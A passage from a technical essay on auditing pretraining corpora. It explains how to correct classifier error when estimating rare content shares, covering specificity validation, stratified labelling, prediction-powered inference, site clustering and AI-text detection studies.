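| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| DCLM's selection | 5.4% | 6.2% |

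False alarms add about half a percentage point to every share. This inflates small shares proportionally more than large ones, so the selections look more alike than they are. After correction, DCLM's selection has six times as much Creative Writing as FineWeb-Edu's, instead of four times.

The contrast also holds under other assumptions about the error rates, as long as they are the same in both selections. The false-alarm terms then cancel, and the true difference is the observed difference divided by *J*. Since *J* can't exceed 1, the true difference is at least the observed 4.1 points. The data also limit how low the specificity can be. A detector with a specificity below 98.7% would flag more than 1.3% of pages even if none were Creative Writing, and the corrected share for FineWeb-Edu's selection would be negative. Edwards and colleagues treat such impossible results as a sign that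 the assumed error rates are wrong for the data.

### Why rare content needs so many pages

To tell a share *p*₁ in one corpus from a share *p*₂ in another, an auditor needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

randomly sampled pages from each. The constant gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is none.

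Suppose stories about AI make up 0.10% of one corpus and 0.15% of another. With perfect labels, an auditor needs about 78,000 pages from each to detect the difference. With a detector that has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the observed shares are 0.59% and 0.63%, and the auditor needs about 477,000 pages from each. The detector narrows the gap only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.045 percentage points, but in the first corpus its false alarms outnumber the stories it correctly flags by more than five to one. Random variation in the false alarms makes the gap harder to detect.

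The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, always with a 50% increase from one corpus to the other.

| True shares | Pages per corpus, perfect labels | Pages per corpus, with the detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1.2 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 12,500 | 1.6 |
| 0.10% and 0.15% | 78,000 | 477,000 | 6 |
| 0.010% and 0.015% | 785,000 | 40 million | 51 |

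The same detector works nearly as well as perfect labels for a format such as Creative Writing, but very poorly for a small subset of that format. The previous section's invented figures for AI stories, 0.0095% before filtering and 0.0135% after, are closest to the last row.

A small classifier can feasibly scan 40 million pages. But these sample sizes assume the auditor knows the detector's error rates exactly, and in practice the auditor has to estimate them from human-labelled pages.

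### Five false alarms in 1,000 pages

Suppose people label 1,000 pages that aren't about AI, and the detector flags five of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5% (a specificity of 99.5%), with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.2%. If the detector flags 0.59% of the corpus, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% implies that 0.42% of pages are about AI, while a rate of 1.2% implies a negative share. The auditor therefore can't distinguish a true share of 0.1% from zero or from 0.4%.

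Edwards and colleagues give a formula that separates the sources of uncertainty. If the auditor scans *n* pages and validates the detector on *m* true cases and *r* non-cases, the variance of the corrected share is

[observed(1 − observed)/*n* + Se(1 − Se) true²/*m* + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − true)²/*r*] / *J*²

The table applies it to a true share of 0.1%, using the same detector.

| Source of uncertainty | Pages | Standard error |
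|---|---|---|
| Scanning a sample of the corpus | 100,000 | 0.027 points |
| Estimating sensitivity | 100 true cases | 0.003 points |
| Estimating specificity | 1,000 non-cases | 0.25 points |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, which scanning more pages does not improve. Even with an unlimited scan, the auditor would need about 95,000 validated non-cases to estimate the share to within 0.05 percentage points. Error in the sensitivity estimate matters much less because it is multiplied by the true share, which is tiny. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing validation labels adaptively between cases and non-cases to narrow the confidence interval. For rare content, most of the labels would go to non-cases.

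Epidemiologists met this problem in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for Covid-19 antibodies and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalyses the survey using 401 validation samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.8%, so false alarms could account for all 50 positives, and the paper concludes that the survey was inconclusive. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020), the survey team later increased its negative samples from 371 to 3,324 to estimate specificity more precisely.

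A false-alarm rate common to both corpora cancels out when an auditor estimates the difference between their shares. It doesn't cancel out of the amplification ratio, which depends on the size of each share. With observed shares of 0.59% and 0.63%, the auditor might be confident that the true share rose by 0.05 points but unable to say whether it rose tenfold or by 10%.

### Labelling more pages where the detector fires

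An auditor can avoid estimating specificity by having people label a sample of the flagged pages. In the example, about 15% of the flagged pages are real AI stories. If people label 1,000 flagged pages, the auditor can estimate that the real AI stories among all flagged pages make up 0.09% of the corpus, with a margin of error of about 0.013 percentage points. The previous section describes this design, which samples flagged and unflagged pages separately.

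Both *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommend using a classifier's score to set each post's chance of being sampled when looking for rare posts that break a platform's rules. A separate label determines whether a sampled post counts as a violation, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

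Stories that the detector missed are harder to measure. If the detector catches 90% of stories, about one unflagged page in 10,000 is a story. Labelling 2,000 unflagged pages would probably turn up none, but the share of stories among unflagged pages could still be as high as 0.15%, which is more than the total share being measured.

Telling 0.10% from 0.15% takes the fewest labels when the auditor labels roughly 2,000 flagged and 9,500 unflagged pages per corpus, a total of 11,500 instead of the 78,000 needed with plain random sampling. That total is optimistic, because the auditor would expect to find only one or two stories among the unflagged pages, too few for the formula to be reliable. Grouping the unflagged pages by detector score should help, because the auditor can then sample more heavily near the cutoff, where most missed stories probably are.

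People also make mistakes when they label rare content. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe a "prevalence effect" in which labellers are more likely to miss positives when positives are rare. In their experiment on a medical labelling platform, giving labellers feedback on a more balanced set of known examples reduced these misses. An auditor could mix known AI stories into the unflagged pages, tell labellers which ones they missed, and leave the added pages out of the count.

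More complex methods choose individual pages to label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) favours items a model is uncertain about, and reports saving over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. But *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning a smoother rule for choosing items. A detector tuned on a few hundred pages may well give poor uncertainty scores, so simple bands are a safer start.

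### Correcting many categories at once

A single specificity for Creative Writing averages over different kinds of pages that aren't Creative Writing. A classifier is more likely to mistake a personal blog for a story than it is to mistake a product page for one. If a filter raises the share of blogs among these pages, the overall false-alarm rate goes up even though the rate for each kind of page stays the same.

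A confusion matrix avoids this by recording how often pages of each true category receive each label. The rates below are invented.

| True format | Labelled Creative Writing | Labelled Personal Blog | Labelled as something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Personal Blog | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| Anything else | 0.2% | 3% | 96.8% |

Each observed share is a sum of contributions from all the true categories. For example, the observed share of Creative Writing is 80% of the true Creative Writing share, plus 2% of the true Personal Blog share, plus 0.2% of the rest. Inverting the matrix solves the three equations together and gives the true shares. Applied to the observed shares in the single-pool experiment, this puts Creative Writing at 1.6% of the pool, 1.0% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 5.9% of DCLM's. The matrix implies overall false-alarm rates of 0.6%, 0.5% and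 0.7%, which differ only because the three sets of pages have different mixes of blogs and other pages.

With all 24 formats, the matrix has 576 entries, and the auditor needs enough labelled pages of every format to estimate them. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes estimating shares as much harder for many categories than for two. The auditor can instead correct each category against all the others and rescale the results to add up to 100%, but this gives up the matrix's main advantage. Inverting the matrix can also produce negative shares. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies, including replacing impossible values with the nearest possible ones and searching only among valid sets of shares. These guarantee a valid answer but add no information about categories that the classifier confuses.

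### Combining human and machine labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) takes a different approach. The auditor runs the detector on a large sample and has people label a small random part of it. The estimate is

(machine share of the large sample) + (human share of the small sample − machine share of the small sample)

Suppose the detector flags 0.59% of a million pages. People label 20,000 pages and find 20 AI stories (0.10%), while the detector flags 118 of the same pages (0.59%). The correction is 0.10% − 0.59%, or −0.49 points, and adding it to the detector's 0.59% for the million pages gives an estimate of 0.10%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the detector is, and the auditor doesn't need to estimate the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

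In this example, though, the detector makes the estimate worse, because its false alarms add more noise than the large sample removes. The standard error is about 0.05 points, compared with 0.022 using only the 20,000 human labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine shares by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.15, which lowers the standard error to 0.021, slightly better than with human labels alone.

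Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb that the weighted method saves a fraction of human labels roughly equal to *R*², the squared correlation between machine and human labels, when the large sample is much bigger than the small one. For a category with a 6.2% share, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, *R*² is about 0.72, so the auditor needs about 28% as many human labels. For AI stories, which have a 0.1% share, *R*² is only 0.14, even though the assumed sensitivity is higher. Telling a 0.10% share from a 0.15% share then takes about 65,000 human labels per corpus instead of 78,000.

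*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels, no other way of combining the same human and machine labels does substantially better than the weighted method in large samples. It also proves that even the unweighted method has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For rare content, an auditor gains more by changing which pages people label than by combining the labels differently.

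### Errors that more pages won't fix

The Rogan-Gladen correction lets an auditor measure error rates once and reuse them for several corpora. This saves labels, but filtering changes the mix of pages, so the error rates may change too. For example, the keyword rules for AI writing flag the word "transformer", and a filter that favours educational pages might keep more lessons on electricity, which those rules could mislabel.

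*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the effect of shared error rates when language models grade other models' answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction enlarged the error because it divides by *J*, which was small.

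Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each group, with an interval for the difference. But a shared correction can mislead even when the values of *J* are similar. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

A moderate difference in error rates could not explain the large gap in Creative Writing. If Creative Writing were actually 1% of both selections, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to be about 4.7% on DCLM's selection and 0.5% on FineWeb-Edu's to produce the observed gap. For AI stories at 0.10% and 0.15%, a change in specificity from 99.50% to 99.45% would produce the whole observed gap. Detecting that change would take around 400,000 human-labelled non-cases from each corpus, which is more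 labels than the comparison would need without a detector. The practical solution is to have people label a sample from each corpus and to use those labels in the estimate instead of assuming equal error rates.

Sampling many pages from the same sites also limits precision. Pages from one site resemble one another, and a detector may misjudge all of them because of the same menu or footer. If an auditor takes *m* pages from each of *k* sites, and the correlation between pages from the same site is *c*, the sample is worth only

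*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

independent pages. With 5,000 sites, 20 pages from each and a correlation of 0.3, the 100,000 pages are worth about 15,000. Taking 200 pages from each site raises the total to a million pages but their worth only to about 16,500. Adding sites helps far more than adding pages. The auditor should also calculate intervals by resampling whole sites, since a single forum could supply much of a corpus's writing on AI safety.

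Detectors classify pages, so validation usually gives page-level error rates, which may not apply to token shares. Suppose half of all AI stories have 500 tokens and half have 9,500, and a detector catches 95% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones. It catches 82.5% of the stories but only 71% of their tokens. If AI stories made up 2% of a corpus's tokens, correcting the detected share with the page-level rate would give about 1.7%, even with no false alarms and every page scanned.

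Weighting each validation page by its length corrects the error rates for token shares when the classifier's errors depend on page length. It also makes those rates less certain, because the long pages dominate. With equal numbers of 500-token and 9,500-token pages, 1,000 weighted validation pages give about as much precision as 550 unweighted ones. The corrected token shares of Creative Writing in this section assume that the classifier's errors don't depend on length.

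### Estimating AI-generated text and detector error together

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) deals with most of these problems at once. It estimates the share of web pages with text that AI has written or edited. The researchers ran Pangram's open detection model on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated 2019 to 2026, and a second detector, Binoculars, on the pages containing English. They set the English cutoffs so that each would wrongly flag 1% of human text in a benchmark.

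The false-alarm rate was much higher on real web pages than the 1% measured on the benchmark. The researchers assumed that almost no web text was AI-generated before 2022, so they treated flags in the 30 older snapshots as false alarms. The Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of pages that contained English and another language. An auditor who relied on the benchmark rate and the model's sensitivity of about 72% would have concluded that AI had written or edited 5% of the English pages and 38% of the bilingual ones, although all of them predate ChatGPT.

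To check their assumption, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the older pages. It flagged two pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the Pangram model had flagged.

The false-alarm rate also varied by type of page.

| English pages from before 2022 | Flagged by the Pangram model | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
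| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

A quality filter that changed only page lengths could therefore make the share of AI-generated text appear to change. If half of a pool's pages were in the longest group and half in the middle one, the Pangram model would wrongly flag about 4.1% of them. If filtering raised the longest group's share to 80%, the model would wrongly flag 5.2%. With Binoculars, the same filter would seem to reduce the share of AI text.

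Nobody had labelled a sample of web pages as AI-written, so the researchers estimated sensitivity from benchmarks instead, on which the Pangram model's sensitivity for English ranged from 66% to 100%. They left out benchmarks that overlapped with the model's training data. Including them would have raised the average sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text from about 72% to 90% and lowered the estimated share of AI text by about a fifth.

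The researchers then estimated the share of AI text and both error rates together. Their Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to the combinations that best fit the flags and benchmark results. Specificity can vary with language, page length, site type and how well connected the site is. If several combinations of error rates fit the data, the interval for the share of AI text widens to include the share each one implies. The estimated share for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

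That interval doesn't account for the clustering of false alarms within sites, which probably comes from page templates. The model has no term for individual sites, and adding one would have meant estimating another 505,974 parameters. The researchers expect the omission to have little effect on their estimates for groups of pages, and half of the sites contributed six pages or fewer.

An auditor could use the same kind of control period to study writing about ChatGPT. Any page a detector flags in a snapshot from before ChatGPT's release must be a false positive, so thousands of validation pages would need no human labels. This wouldn't work for robot stories or essays on AI safety, which people were writing long before the first snapshot.

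A control period also can't show whether specificity stayed the same afterwards. If a detector flags more pages each year, the content may be becoming more common or the detector may be making more false alarms. The researchers' main model lets the error rates change once, after 2021. In 15 versions of the model that allow this change, including the main one, the estimate for August 2026 was between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with constant error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let specificity drift gradually, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Gradual drift fitted the pilot data about as well as a single change, so they describe their estimate as conditional on specificity having changed only once.
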